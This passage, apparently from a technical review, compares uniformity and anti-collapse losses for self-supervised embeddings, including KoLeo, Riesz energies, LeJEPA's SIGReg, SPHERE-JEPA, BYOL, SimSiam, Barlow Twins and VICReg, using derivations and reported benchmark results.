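Mean cosine corresponds to the first power in this sum and mean squared cosine to the second. The uniform distribution minimizes the average of every power, but other distributions reach the same minimum for any single power. For example, opposite clusters also minimize the average of the first power, and clusters at right angles minimize the average of the second. Only the uniform distribution minimizes all of these averages, so it is the only minimizer of the Gaussian loss.

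The second power is also a borderline case. Ehler and Okoudjou studied the sum of |c|ᵖ over all pairs for different exponents p. For any p below 2, if the number of vectors is a multiple of d, the only minimizers are repeated copies of d perpendicular vectors, some of which may point the opposite way. A loss that averaged the absolute cosine instead of the squared cosine would therefore favour clusters.

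When the exponent p is above 2, clusters have a higher loss than the uniform distribution. With p = 4, the average is 1/d for d clusters on the axes and 3/(d(d + 2)) for the uniform distribution, so the clusters' average is 86 times higher in 256 dimensions. Replacing the square in the Contraction Mapping Model's loss with a fourth power would therefore remove the tie, but pairs that are already nearly perpendicular would then receive almost no push.

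In high dimensions, the Gaussian loss at t = 2 is not much better at detecting clusters. With 256 clusters on the axes of a 256-dimensional space, the loss is −3.81, compared with −3.97 for the uniform distribution, its unique minimizer. A larger t gives the higher powers more weight, and at t = 8 the loss is about −5.5 for the clusters and −15.5 for the uniform distribution.

### Inverse-distance energies

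Losses based on inverse distance come from physics. The Thomson problem is to find the arrangement of N electrons on a sphere that has the least electrostatic energy. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy*, turned a general form of this energy into a loss for neural networks:

E_s = Σᵢ≠ⱼ 1/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ˢ

These are called Riesz energies. The Thomson problem has s = 1. At s = 0, the logarithm of the inverse distance usually replaces the power. As s grows, the closest pairs dominate, and in the limit only the smallest distance matters. Maximizing that distance is the Tammes problem, which has known solutions only for special numbers of points and dimensions.

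The energy becomes infinite when two vectors coincide, so no clustered arrangement of a finite set can minimize it. Liu and colleagues cite theorems showing that, for every s, the best arrangements approach the uniform distribution as N grows. For a fixed N, the best arrangement can depend on s.

Liu and colleagues applied the energy to weights rather than features, to stop the neurons in a layer from duplicating one another. Each w is the list of one neuron's weights, scaled to length one.

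When the energy loss is applied to weights, two neurons in a plane end up pointing in opposite directions, which Liu and colleagues regard as redundant because they lie on the same line. Their "half-space" version adds a virtual neuron −w for every neuron w and computes the energy of the whole set. Two neurons then settle at right angles, as they would with the squared cosine, but identical neurons still have infinite energy. On CIFAR-100, with s = 2, the energy loss reduced a network's test error from 28.13% to 27.15%, and the half-space version reduced it to 25.61%. These results support spreading out weights but provide little evidence about spreading out features.

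A figure in the same work illustrates the clustering problem with ten neurons on an ordinary sphere. Liu and colleagues first optimized them with a common penalty, the Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I, where the columns of W are the neurons. For unit vectors, the square of this norm is the sum of the squared cosines between different neurons. With this penalty the neurons tended to group together, whereas the energy loss spread them over the sphere. A follow-up, *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* (2021), added several other objectives for spreading weights and noted that the energy can use the angle between two vectors instead of their distance.

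### KoLeo and the nearest neighbour

KoLeo pushes each vector away from its nearest neighbour only. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018), in *Spreading vectors for similarity search*, introduced it as

L_KoLeo = −(1/n) Σᵢ log ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = minⱼ≠ᵢ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

The name comes from Kozachenko and Leonenko, who published the entropy estimator behind the loss in 1987. The idea is that a vector with a close neighbour probably lies in a dense region. Suppose n vectors have density p(zᵢ) around zᵢ. A ball that just reaches the nearest neighbour contains about one other vector, so

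n · p(zᵢ) · V · ρᵢᵈ ≈ 1

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Taking logarithms gives

−log p(zᵢ) ≈ d log ρᵢ + log n + log V

Averaging the right-hand side over all the vectors therefore estimates the entropy. The full estimator, given in *Batch norm with entropic regularization turns deterministic autoencoders into generative models* (2020), also adds Euler's constant, about 0.577. KoLeo keeps only the part that depends on the vectors. The estimator is biased, but the bias does not affect training as long as it stays roughly constant.

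Tokarchuk and colleagues point out that the estimator does not formally apply on a sphere, because the sphere's surface has no volume in the surrounding space. Its local dimension is d − 1 instead of d. For a training loss, this changes only a constant factor, and minimizing KoLeo still favours a uniform density.

Sablayrolles and colleagues wanted to spread the vectors evenly so that a fixed grid of codes could compress them efficiently. They combined KoLeo with a loss that keeps neighbours close, and measured how often one vector's nearest neighbour was farther away than another vector's hundredth-nearest. This would happen about half the time in a very uneven space and almost never in a uniform one. Their network reduced the rate from 20.8% to 5.0%.

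Unlike the squared cosine, KoLeo can also detect the winding curve. If 10,000 vectors are evenly spaced along the curve, neighbours are about 0.05 apart and the loss is about 3.1. If the 10,000 vectors instead point in random directions in 256 dimensions, each one's nearest neighbour is typically about 1.2 away and the loss is about −0.2. The contrast is much weaker in a batch of a few hundred, because even vectors on the curve are then seldom very close together.

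However, near-duplicates cause numerical problems. The derivative of −log ρ has size 1/ρ, so the push is 2 at a distance of 0.5 and 1,000 at a distance of 0.001. At a distance of zero, the loss is infinite and the push has no direction. *Sourcerer* (2024), which uses the same estimator as a training objective, counts only the non-zero distances. This keeps the average finite, but exact duplicates receive no push. Adding a small constant ε to each distance also keeps the loss finite and limits the push to 1/ε, which may still be very large. The problem is worse for inverse-distance energies, whose push grows as 1/r² when s = 1.

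KoLeo would work against alignment if it treated two copies of one image as neighbours, because the copies are near-duplicates by design. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) avoids this by taking the nearest neighbour only among other images. Different files that show nearly the same picture can still be neighbours, and the loss pushes these pairs apart harder than any others.

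### Repulsion with a cut-off

Hypersolid, a method for learning image features, uses a loss that ignores most pairs. Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo (2026), in *Hypersolid*, define it as

L = average over pairs of max(0, cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) − α) / (1 − α)

with α = 0.9. A pair with a cosine of 0.95 contributes 0.5, and a pair below 0.9 contributes nothing and receives no push. The cut-off corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees, or a distance of 0.45.

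Unlike the other losses used for features, this one deliberately repels copies of the same image too. Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo intend this to preserve some of the variation among copies. Another term pulls each copy towards a shared target, formed by taking the largest value of each coordinate across all the copies. The repulsion between two vectors is proportional to the sine of the angle between them, so it is weak when they almost coincide. This avoids KoLeo's numerical trouble, but it also means that no force separates exact duplicates.

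The loss is zero whenever no pair is above the cut-off, which can happen even with a great deal of dimensional collapse. At most 13 vectors fit on a circle under this condition, but the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. A standard argument, which divides the area of the sphere by the area of a cap with a 25.8-degree radius, shows that more than 14 million fit in 20 dimensions. An embedding with 1,024 coordinates could therefore leave over 1,000 of them unused and still have no repulsion loss on a dataset of several million vectors.

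Hypersolid's features are nevertheless widely spread. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo measured an average angle of 83.5 degrees between the vectors of different images, compared with 74.4 for SimCLR, although Hypersolid's effective rank was lower (1,013 against 1,372). The repulsion alone probably does not explain the wide angles, because removing a very weak penalty on vector length reduced the average angle to 72.0 degrees and the effective rank to 800.

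### How much the differences matter in training

Within a small batch, most of these losses favour nearly the same arrangement. The mean pairwise cosine of N unit vectors is at least −1/(N − 1), so their average squared distance is at most 2N/(N − 1). The Gaussian function, the inverse distance and −log r are all decreasing, convex functions of the squared distance, so their averages are lowest when every squared distance equals that bound. This is possible when N is at most d + 1, and the vectors then form the regular simplex that also minimizes several contrastive losses. The argument also covers KoLeo, because a vector's distance to its nearest neighbour is never greater than its average distance to the other vectors.

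For 256 vectors, every pairwise cosine is −0.004 in the simplex and 0 at the minimum of the squared-cosine loss, a difference too small to matter much. The difference is large only for very small sets, such as two vectors, which sit at opposite poles in the simplex but at right angles under the squared-cosine loss.

Clusters can be detected in a batch when different inputs share a vector. With 256 equal clusters on the axes of a 256-dimensional space, a random batch of 256 inputs contains about 128 pairs from the same cluster. The KoLeo and inverse-distance losses are then infinite, and the Gaussian and threshold losses are higher than they would be for uniform vectors. The squared cosine averages 1/256 for both the clustered and the uniform vectors.

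Training also does not always reach the theoretically best arrangement. Tokarchuk and colleagues tested this by moving points directly, without a network. With 24 points on an ordinary sphere, KoLeo and a similar nearest-neighbour loss came closest to the known solution of the Tammes problem. With 20,000 points in 64 dimensions, the result depended on the points' starting positions. Losses that average over all pairs were more effective at spreading points that started in a tight clump, but when the points started randomly scattered, only the nearest-neighbour losses increased the smallest distance between them.

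One of their own losses, sliced dispersion, avoids comparing pairs. It projects all the vectors onto a randomly chosen great circle, where the ideal arrangement is simply even spacing. It then sorts the angles θᵢ, matches them in order to evenly spaced angles θ̂ᵢ with the same average, and computes

½ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)²

For the four-point example, this gives 0 for the square, 1.23 for opposite clusters and 2.47 for clusters at right angles. Sorting n angles takes far fewer steps than comparing n² pairs. In the test with 20,000 points, sliced dispersion made the fastest early progress when the points started in a clump, but it did not increase the smallest distance between points when they started at random positions.

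Tokarchuk and colleagues also used the losses to place 200 "prototypes", fixed target vectors for the classes of an image classifier. In 200 dimensions, the Gaussian and inverse-distance losses put every pair of prototypes about 90.3 degrees apart, as in a regular simplex. Classifiers trained on these targets reached only about 34.5% accuracy, compared with 43.3% for a nearest-neighbour loss whose closest prototypes were 89.4 degrees apart. Such a small difference in the smallest angle can hardly explain the gap in accuracy. In 50 dimensions, the Gaussian loss gave the best accuracy (43.9%), although its closest prototypes were only 70 degrees apart, compared with 84 degrees for the nearest-neighbour loss.

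## Is a uniform sphere a better target than a Gaussian cloud?

Pairwise losses push vectors apart without specifying where they should end up. A loss can instead start from a chosen distribution and penalize a batch for differing from it. The Wasserstein distance of Fang and colleagues can be used this way, but it depends only on the mean and covariance. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare the whole shape of the batch with an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same variance in every direction. Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026), in *SPHERE-JEPA*, use almost the same procedure but replace the cloud with the uniform distribution on the unit hypersphere. Each group proves that its own target is optimal. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that learns by predicting the embedding of one view of an input from another.)

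### How LeJEPA compares a batch with a Gaussian

LeJEPA does not scale embeddings to length one. Its anti-collapse loss, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), takes a batch of N embeddings through four steps:

1. Draw random directions, each a unit vector a. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024 of them, with new ones for every batch.
2. Project every embedding z onto each direction by computing a·z. This gives N numbers per direction.
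3. Use the Epps–Pulley test to measure how far those N numbers are from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Average the results over the directions.

The Epps–Pulley test works with characteristic functions. For a sample of numbers x, the characteristic function φ̂(t) is the average of exp(itx) = cos(tx) + i sin(tx) at frequency t. For a standard normal distribution it is e^(−t²/2). The test computes

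EP = N ∫ |φ̂(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² e^(−t²/2) dt

where the last factor gives high frequencies less weight. Balestriero and LeCun approximate the integral with 17 values of t between −5 and 5.

Suppose N = 256. A normal sample gives an EP of about 1.06 on average, rather than 0, because any finite sample deviates a little. If all the numbers are zero, as they could be at complete collapse, φ̂(t) is always 1 and EP is 105. If half are at 1 and half at −1, φ̂(t) = cos t and EP is 28. This sample has mean 0 and variance 1, so a loss that checked only the mean and variance would not penalize it.

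SIGReg uses sines and cosines, which are bounded, so one embedding cannot produce a huge gradient the way near-duplicates can with KoLeo. The full training loss is 0.95 times an alignment loss plus 0.05 times SIGReg.

### Why projections are enough

Two distributions are the same if all their one-dimensional projections are the same (Cramér and Wold, 1936). The characteristic function of a distribution of vectors z is the average of exp(is·z), where s is a vector. Any s is a number t times a unit vector a, so s·z = t(a·z). The full characteristic function therefore contains the same information as the characteristic functions of all the projections, and it determines the distribution.

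Checking a few fixed directions would not be enough to tell whether a cloud of points is Gaussian. Let x be a standard normal number and let each point be (x, x) or (x, −x) with equal probability. The points form an X, but each coordinate is standard normal and the two are uncorrelated. The X shows up only in other directions, such as the diagonal, where half of the points project to zero. Balestriero and LeCun put an X like this in two of 1,024 dimensions, and SIGReg corrected it using only ten new directions at each step. They also found that 16 new directions per step worked better than a fixed set of thousands.

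### What it costs

The number of projections grows in proportion to the batch size, unlike the number of pairs. With 1,024 directions, a batch of 65,536 needs 67 million projections, compared with 2.1 billion pairs. Several processors can also share the work easily, because they only need to combine averages.

For ordinary batches, though, SIGReg takes more computation. A batch of 256 needs 262,144 projections but has only 32,640 pairs. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026), SIGReg with 4,096 directions took 35 to 164 times as long as the paper's own pairwise loss on one graphics card, for batches of 224 to 1,024.

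The two kinds of loss are also closely related. Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA*, prove that averaging the Epps–Pulley test over every possible direction gives a maximum mean discrepancy, the same distance that appears in the proof for the uniformity loss. For LeJEPA in high dimensions, each pair then contributes approximately

1 / √(1 + ‖x − y‖²/d)

which falls as the vectors x and y move apart. A separate term, which depends on each vector's length, stops the cloud from expanding forever. SIGReg is therefore a noisy estimate of a pairwise repulsion loss.

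### How different are the two targets?

A Gaussian vector in d dimensions has a uniformly random direction and an independent random length. Scaling it to length one gives the uniform distribution on the sphere, so the two targets differ only in length. In two dimensions, the standard deviation of the length is about half its mean. In 256 dimensions, the mean length is about 16 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so the Gaussian cloud is a thin shell.

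LeJEPA's loss is nearly the same for that shell as for a sphere. For 512 vectors in 256 dimensions, its expected value is only about 0.2% higher when every vector has length exactly 16 than when the lengths vary as they do in a Gaussian cloud.

SPHERE-JEPA scales the embeddings to length one before projecting them. Each projection of the uniform distribution then has a density proportional to

(1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), for t between −1 and 1

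which is close to a normal distribution with variance 1/d when d is large. The rest of the procedure is the same as LeJEPA's.

Because these projections are so short, the loss barely penalizes collapse into two opposite clusters. In the formula from *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA*, a pair of unit vectors with cosine c contributes the average of exp(−(1 − c)t²) over this density. In 256 dimensions, t² averages 1/256, so a pair's contribution falls only from 1 for identical vectors to 0.992 for opposite ones. The loss therefore behaves almost like the mean cosine, and two opposite clusters incur only about 0.6% of the penalty for complete collapse, compared with about 35% for vectors of length 16 under LeJEPA.

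An implementation can avoid this by rescaling the vectors before the test. *Asymmetric Within-Document Predictive Learning for Scientific Document Representation* (2026) does something similar for text. It scales embeddings to length one, stretches each coordinate to variance one, and then applies SIGReg.

### Two proofs with different answers

The later task is unknown during training, so both arguments concern which distribution of features keeps a simple predictor's bias, or systematic error, as low as possible over a whole class of tasks.

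| | LeJEPA | SPHERE-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions considered | Smooth densities in flat space with fixed total variance | Smooth densities in flat space or on closed surfaces |
| Linear probe | Hardest linear task | Hardest linear task |
| Neighbour averaging | All neighbours within a fixed radius, averaged over tasks with random slopes | A fixed number of neighbours, hardest task with limited curvature |
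| Kernel method | Local weighted average, hardest task with limited slope and curvature | Ridge regression with an exponential kernel |
| Optimum | Isotropic Gaussian | Uniform sphere |

A linear probe's worst-case loss is lowest when variance is equal in every direction. The Gaussian and the sphere both meet this condition, so the probe gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A probe trained with a penalty λ on its weights loses a fraction λ/(v + λ) of any signal along a direction with variance v. With λ = 1 and variances of 1.5 and 0.5, the worst loss is 1/1.5, or 67%. With equal variances of 1, it is 50%. Unequal variance can still be better for a particular task. One that depends on the direction with variance 1.5 would lose 40%, and Das and Chaudhari argue that natural tasks have structure that can make uneven features helpful.

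The difference comes from the neighbour methods. Suppose a predictor labels a point by averaging the labels η of all points within radius r. In d dimensions, Balestriero and LeCun show that its bias is approximately

r²/(d + 2) · (∇η·∇log p + ½Δη)

where p is the density of the features and Δη measures the curvature of η. The product of slopes appears because more neighbours lie on the denser side, which pulls the average towards their labels. If the slopes of η are random and favour no direction, the part of the squared bias that depends on p is proportional to the average of ‖∇log p‖², called the Fisher information. For a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the lowest Fisher information of any smooth density.

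In flat space, a uniform density has to end somewhere. A uniform ball, for example, has zero slope inside but drops abruptly to zero at its edge, so the smoothness assumption rules it out. A sphere has no edge, so a uniform density on it has zero slope everywhere. LeJEPA's proof cannot cover this case because a distribution confined to a sphere has no density in the surrounding space.

Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues extend the analysis to curved surfaces. They also fix the number of neighbours, as k-NN normally does, instead of the radius, so the neighbourhood is wider where points are sparse. On any closed surface, the uniform density then has the lowest worst-case bias as the dataset grows. In flat space, the leading term of the worst-case bias grows without limit for every positive smooth density, including the Gaussian.

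This result would support a uniform torus as much as a uniform sphere. The case for the sphere in particular comes from kernel ridge regression with the kernel exp(κx·y), which is a penalized linear fit in a much larger feature space. If the mean squared length is fixed at 1, the worst-case bias is lowest when the directions are spread evenly and all the lengths are equal.

That step depends heavily on how the class of tasks is defined. For a task of fixed size along a feature-space direction with eigenvalue μ, the error is proportional to λ/(μ + λ), which falls as μ grows. But the proof allows tasks of size up to μ, so the error becomes μλ/(μ + λ), which rises with μ. Distributions with a small largest eigenvalue therefore do better in the proof, partly because their tasks are smaller.

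Both neighbour arguments also assume very small neighbourhoods. In m dimensions, the radius of a neighbourhood containing k of n data points scales as (k/n)^(1/m). With 1.28 million images, k = 1 and m = 255, this factor is 0.95, so neighbours are hardly closer than random points. Real features may vary in far fewer dimensions locally, but then they don't follow either target.

Length can still affect k-NN in high dimensions. In any dimension, about a third of the variance in Gaussian vectors' squared distances from a fixed point of typical length comes from differences in the vectors' lengths. Short vectors therefore tend to be among the nearest neighbours of many other vectors. Comparing vectors by cosine removes this effect without changing the training.

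### What happened in experiments

Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues trained both methods with 1,024 directions and the same regularizer weight, which they did not tune for SPHERE-JEPA. A vision transformer (ViT) is a kind of image network. Galaxy10 contains images of ten types of galaxy, and ADE20K tests whether a network can label every pixel of a scene.

| Test | Backbone | Training runs | LeJEPA | SPHERE-JEPA |
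|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, linear probe | ViT-B/14 | 1 | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet-1K, k-NN | ViT-B/14 | 1 | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| ImageNet-100, linear probe | ResNet-18 | 4 | 72.5% | 71.2% |
| ImageNet-100, k-NN | ResNet-18 | 4 | 67.6% | 65.7% |
| Galaxy10, linear probe | ResNet-50 | 4 | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Galaxy10, k-NN | ResNet-50 | 4 | 70.6% | 68.7% |
| ImageNet-100, linear probe | ViT-Tiny | 4 | 70.7% | 71.9% |
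| ImageNet-100, k-NN | ViT-Tiny | 4 | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| ADE20K, overlap with true regions | ViT-Tiny | 4 | 11.8% | 12.9% |

Nicollier and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that SPHERE-JEPA consistently matches or beats LeJEPA on standard benchmarks, but that is no longer true of these results. With four runs each, the gaps are about 2.5 to 6 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But which method does better on ImageNet-100 depends on the backbone, which suggests that the network and its training settings matter at least as much as the target.

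The ImageNet-1K result is weaker evidence because it comes from a single run with a low baseline. Das and Chaudhari trained LeJEPA for the same 100 epochs with a similar network, ViT-B/16, and reached 72.1%, almost 13 points above that baseline. When Nicollier and colleagues used a slowly updated copy of the network to supply the alignment targets, their LeJEPA result rose to 68.2% and SPHERE-JEPA's to 69.3%, narrowing the gap to 1.1 points.

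The sphere's largest advantage came in texture retrieval. The task is to take one altered view of an artificial texture and find another view of the same texture among about 100 similar images. Using backbone features, SPHERE-JEPA scored a mean average precision of 91.8 and LeJEPA scored 85.5, where 100 means the right image always ranks highest. Most of this gap comes from wood, one of the four texture families, where SPHERE-JEPA scored 95.9 and LeJEPA scored 75.7. On the other three, SPHERE-JEPA led by an average of 1.8 points.

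### The loss and the tests use different vectors

Both proofs are about the vectors that the predictor takes as input. In these experiments, the loss acted on the projector's output, while the linear probes and k-NN tests used the backbone features. A nonlinear projector can turn very uneven features into an even cloud or sphere, so the proofs don't directly apply to the backbone. Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues similarly point out that normalizing LeJEPA's embeddings after training would not give it the same backbone features as SPHERE-JEPA.

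If the backbone inherited the target's shape, the theory would predict equal results for linear probes and an advantage for the sphere in k-NN. The reverse happened on ImageNet-1K, and both ResNet comparisons also favoured LeJEPA in k-NN. Texture retrieval fits the prediction better, since it relies on nearest neighbours and the sphere also led when the test used the projector's output (92.9 against 85.6). But BYOL, which has no repulsion loss, beat both methods on that output for all four texture families.

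How a method enforces uniformity may matter more than whether it targets a sphere or a Gaussian. *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA* reports that replacing the random projections with exact pairwise losses improved the linear probe by up to 1.3 points on ImageNet-100 and 5.1 on Galaxy10. The Galaxy10 gain is larger than LeJEPA's 2.9-point lead over the original SPHERE-JEPA, although the settings may differ. The pairwise losses also used different functions of the cosine, so removing the noise of random directions may not explain the whole gain.

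*LocaLeJEPA* (Tandon, Borgi and colleagues, 2026) tried a third target, a uniform ball. It divides each batch into clusters and compares each cluster with a ball, but even with a single cluster the ball did better than LeJEPA's Gaussian on three backbones. This is weak support for the sphere, even though almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface in high dimensions. The projections of a large ball, a sphere and a Gaussian are nearly identical in high dimensions, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the target's shape.

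### Follow-ups in other fields

Researchers have also used the Gaussian target outside image classification. *LeWorldModel* (2026) applies it to a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. The model trained stably from raw pixels, but the regularizer was less effective in simple environments with little variety. Data with only a few degrees of freedom cannot easily fill a high-dimensional cloud, and it would be just as hard for them to fill a high-dimensional sphere. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a model that also proposes actions.

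Other work compares SIGReg with VICReg, which constrains only variances and correlations. In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026), the two methods improved results on a similar share of games, but SIGReg's average improvement was larger. In *BRepJEPA* (2026), which learns from computer-aided design models, SIGReg scored 1.9 points higher than VICReg on one benchmark, and the two differed by less than 0.2 points on two others. These comparisons give some support to matching the full distribution, but they do not test a Gaussian against a sphere.

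### Do trained embeddings reach the target?

Das and Chaudhari found that LeJEPA's embeddings are not an isotropic Gaussian. They built batches of 256 vectors that used only 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. Every batch passed the test as Gaussian, and so did 90% of batches that used only 32 dimensions.

The reason is sampling noise. If the vectors use r of d dimensions evenly, the variance of their projections differs from one direction to another by a typical amount of

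√(2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)))

which is 0.10 for r = 48 and d = 64. But even when the true variance is 1, the variance measured from 256 samples typically misses it by √(2/256), or 0.09. Using more directions does not reduce this error, while a larger batch does: with 1,024 vectors, the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches. Duplicates are also hard to detect. If every vector in a batch had an exact copy, the expected loss would only double.

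A batch that passes the test can still produce a useful gradient, since small updates may add up over many batches. But they did not add up to full isotropy in a LeJEPA network with 64-dimensional embeddings that Das and Chaudhari tracked during training. Their measure was the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances in the spectrum. Like effective rank, it counts the directions in use. It rose from 22.6 at epoch 40 to only 40.0 at epoch 200.

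*VISReg* (2026) identifies another weakness in SIGReg, whose gradient fades as the embeddings collapse. To fix this, it controls the size of the cloud separately from its shape. After 100 epochs on ImageNet-1K with a ViT-L/14, it matched LeJEPA's linear-probe accuracy of 75.6%.

Alignment also pulls embeddings away from the Gaussian target. When the copies of an image point in different directions, shortening their vectors brings them closer together. Ambiguous images therefore tend to get shorter embeddings, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian, length is independent of direction. To test whether enforcing this independence helps, Das and Chaudhari trained a ViT-B on ImageNet-100 with separate penalties for length and direction. Accuracy was 81.0% with these two penalties and 80.0% when they added a third for dependence between length and direction. SIGReg reached 78.9%, and PolarReg, a refined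 version without the third penalty, reached 82.4%.

Like LeJEPA and SPHERE-JEPA, PolarReg aims for uniform directions, but it lets an embedding's length carry information. In a PolarReg network trained on ImageNet-1K, linear-probe accuracy was 76.7% over all validation images and 91.8% for the 10% with the longest embeddings. Scaling embeddings to length one removes this signal from them, although the backbone features may retain it.

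## Can collapse be prevented without a repulsion loss?

Several widely used methods avoid complete collapse without a term that pushes different images apart. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) lists a linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 of 69.3% for SimCLR, which uses repulsion, compared with 71.3% for SimSiam, 73.2% for both Barlow Twins and VICReg, and 74.3% for BYOL. SimSiam and BYOL treat the two copies of an image differently, while Barlow Twins and VICReg penalize redundant coordinates.

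### Predicting a fixed target

BYOL and SimSiam add a predictor, a small network that estimates one copy's embedding (the target) from the other's. Stop-gradient prevents the loss from changing the target directly. SimSiam uses the same encoder for both embeddings, while BYOL computes the target with a second encoder whose weights are a moving average of the first encoder's past weights.

A constant output still minimizes this loss, so the explanation has to come from the training process. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, worked it out for linear networks, and one dimension is enough to show the idea. Suppose the encoder multiplies its input by w and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The images have variance 1, and each copy adds independent noise with variance σ². For copies x₁ and x₂, the loss is

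½ E[(p·w·x₁ − w·x₂)²]

Without stop-gradient, the loss is w² times a positive number, so shrinking w always lowers it and w decays to zero. With stop-gradient, only the first w responds to the loss, and

dw/dt = p·w·(1 − (1 + σ²)p)

The best predictor has p = 1/(1 + σ²). While p is positive but below this value, the predictions are too small, so training increases w to enlarge them. This also enlarges the target, so w can keep growing until p reaches 1/(1 + σ²). With no predictor, p is 1 and dw/dt = −σ²w, so w shrinks to zero despite the stop-gradient. This fits the finding that BYOL and SimSiam collapse if either the predictor or the stop-gradient is missing.

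It also suggests why a perfect predictor works poorly. If p is always at its best value, w never grows. Tian and colleagues got at most 41% accuracy on STL-10, a small image dataset, when they repeatedly set a linear predictor to its optimum, compared with 74–75% when they trained the predictor by gradient descent.

Escaping collapse also depends on the starting point. With weight decay of strength η, w² becomes proportional to p², and for SimSiam the equation for p becomes

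dp/dt = p²(1 − (1 + σ²)p) − ηp

If σ² = 0.25 and η = 0.1, a direction that starts with p above 0.117 settles at 0.683, while one starting below that decays to zero. With the same σ², every direction collapses if η is above 0.2. In a network with many dimensions, each direction follows its own version of this equation, so some can disappear while others grow. The theory therefore explains how these methods avoid complete collapse, but it still allows dimensional collapse. Tian and colleagues saw some eigenvalues shrink towards zero when they trained BYOL on STL-10.

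The derivation assumes that the data and the noise vary equally in all directions, and that the predictor is symmetric. It also doesn't scale vectors to length one, so collapse in the theory means zero weights, not a shared direction on the sphere. An experiment on ImageNet still gives some reason to trust the theory. Tian and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with one calculated from the correlation matrix of its inputs. Along each eigenvector, it multiplies the embedding by a small constant plus the square root of the eigenvalue. After 300 epochs, this version of BYOL reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for the usual two-layer one. *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (2021) extends the rule to powers other than the square root.

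*The Edge of Orthogonality* (Richemond, Tam and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best linear predictor is close to an orthogonal projection, which keeps some directions unchanged and removes the rest. This is consistent with the equation above, where p ends up either close to 1 or at zero when there is little noise and little weight decay.

### Partial collapse in small networks

SimSiam avoids collapse with a ResNet-50, but not with smaller networks. In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) trained it on ImageNet with three sizes of ResNet and found partial dimensional collapse in the two smaller ones.

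To measure collapse, they sort the singular values of the features from largest to smallest and calculate the share of the total in the first one, the first two, and so on. The average of these shares is about 0.5 if all the singular values are equal, about 0.75 if half are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 if only one is above zero.

The amount of data mattered as much as the size of the network. A ResNet-18 trained on 1% of ImageNet did not collapse, but it collapsed slightly at 5% and heavily at 10% and above. Its k-NN accuracy peaked at 5%, although the loss on held-out images kept improving with more data. Li and colleagues conclude that SimSiam collapses when the network is too small for its dataset.

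This led them to a remedy that changes only the order of the data. They split ImageNet into 100 chunks and trained on each chunk intensively before discarding it. A hybrid version did this for the first 40 chunks and then switched to ordinary training. The table shows each method's linear-probe accuracy after the same number of training steps.

| Network | Ordinary training | One chunk at a time | Hybrid |
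|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.0% | 44.5% | 48.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 16.8% | 45.0% | 50.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.1% | 55.9% | 67.6% |

ResNet-34 has more layers than ResNet-18 but does worse with ordinary training. Li and colleagues suggest that adding layers makes a network more likely to lose information unless it is also made wider. A wider 26-layer network reached 61.7% with fewer weights than ResNet-34, but some of the gain may come from its having 2,048 features instead of 512.

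Neither BYOL nor the contrastive method MoCo v3 collapsed with a ResNet-18, and they reached 47.6% and 53.8% respectively. Repulsion can therefore protect a small network from collapse, but BYOL's moving average also seems to be enough.

Across 22 SimSiam models, the collapse measure alone explained 21% of the variation in linear-probe accuracy and the loss alone 6%, but together they explained 95%. A low loss can come from either good predictions or collapsed features, which are easy to predict, so it helps to know both. All 22 models were ResNet-18s or ResNet-34s, so this relationship may not hold for other networks.

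### Penalizing redundant coordinates

Barlow Twins and VICReg rule out collapse through the loss itself. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute the correlation C_ij between coordinate i of the first copies and coordinate j of the second copies, over a batch of images. The loss is

Σᵢ (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ C_ij²

The first sum is zero when every coordinate is perfectly correlated between the two copies. A coordinate that is the same for all images cannot meet this condition, because it has no variation to correlate. The second sum penalizes coordinates that repeat one another. The best value of λ was 0.005, which is small partly because the second sum has far more terms than the first (67 million for 8,192 coordinates).

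In 300-epoch training runs, the full loss gave 71.4% accuracy. The first sum alone gave 57.3%, and the second alone gave 0.1%, which is chance level. With the first sum alone, coordinates can duplicate one another, as they did when Hua and colleagues only rescaled them.

VICReg combines its variance and covariance penalties with an invariance term, the average squared distance between the embeddings of two copies. The weights are 25 for invariance, 25 for variance and 1 for covariance, and the threshold for each coordinate's standard deviation is 1.

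The variance and covariance terms apply to each set of copies separately, so the two copies can go through different networks or be different kinds of data, such as an image and its caption.

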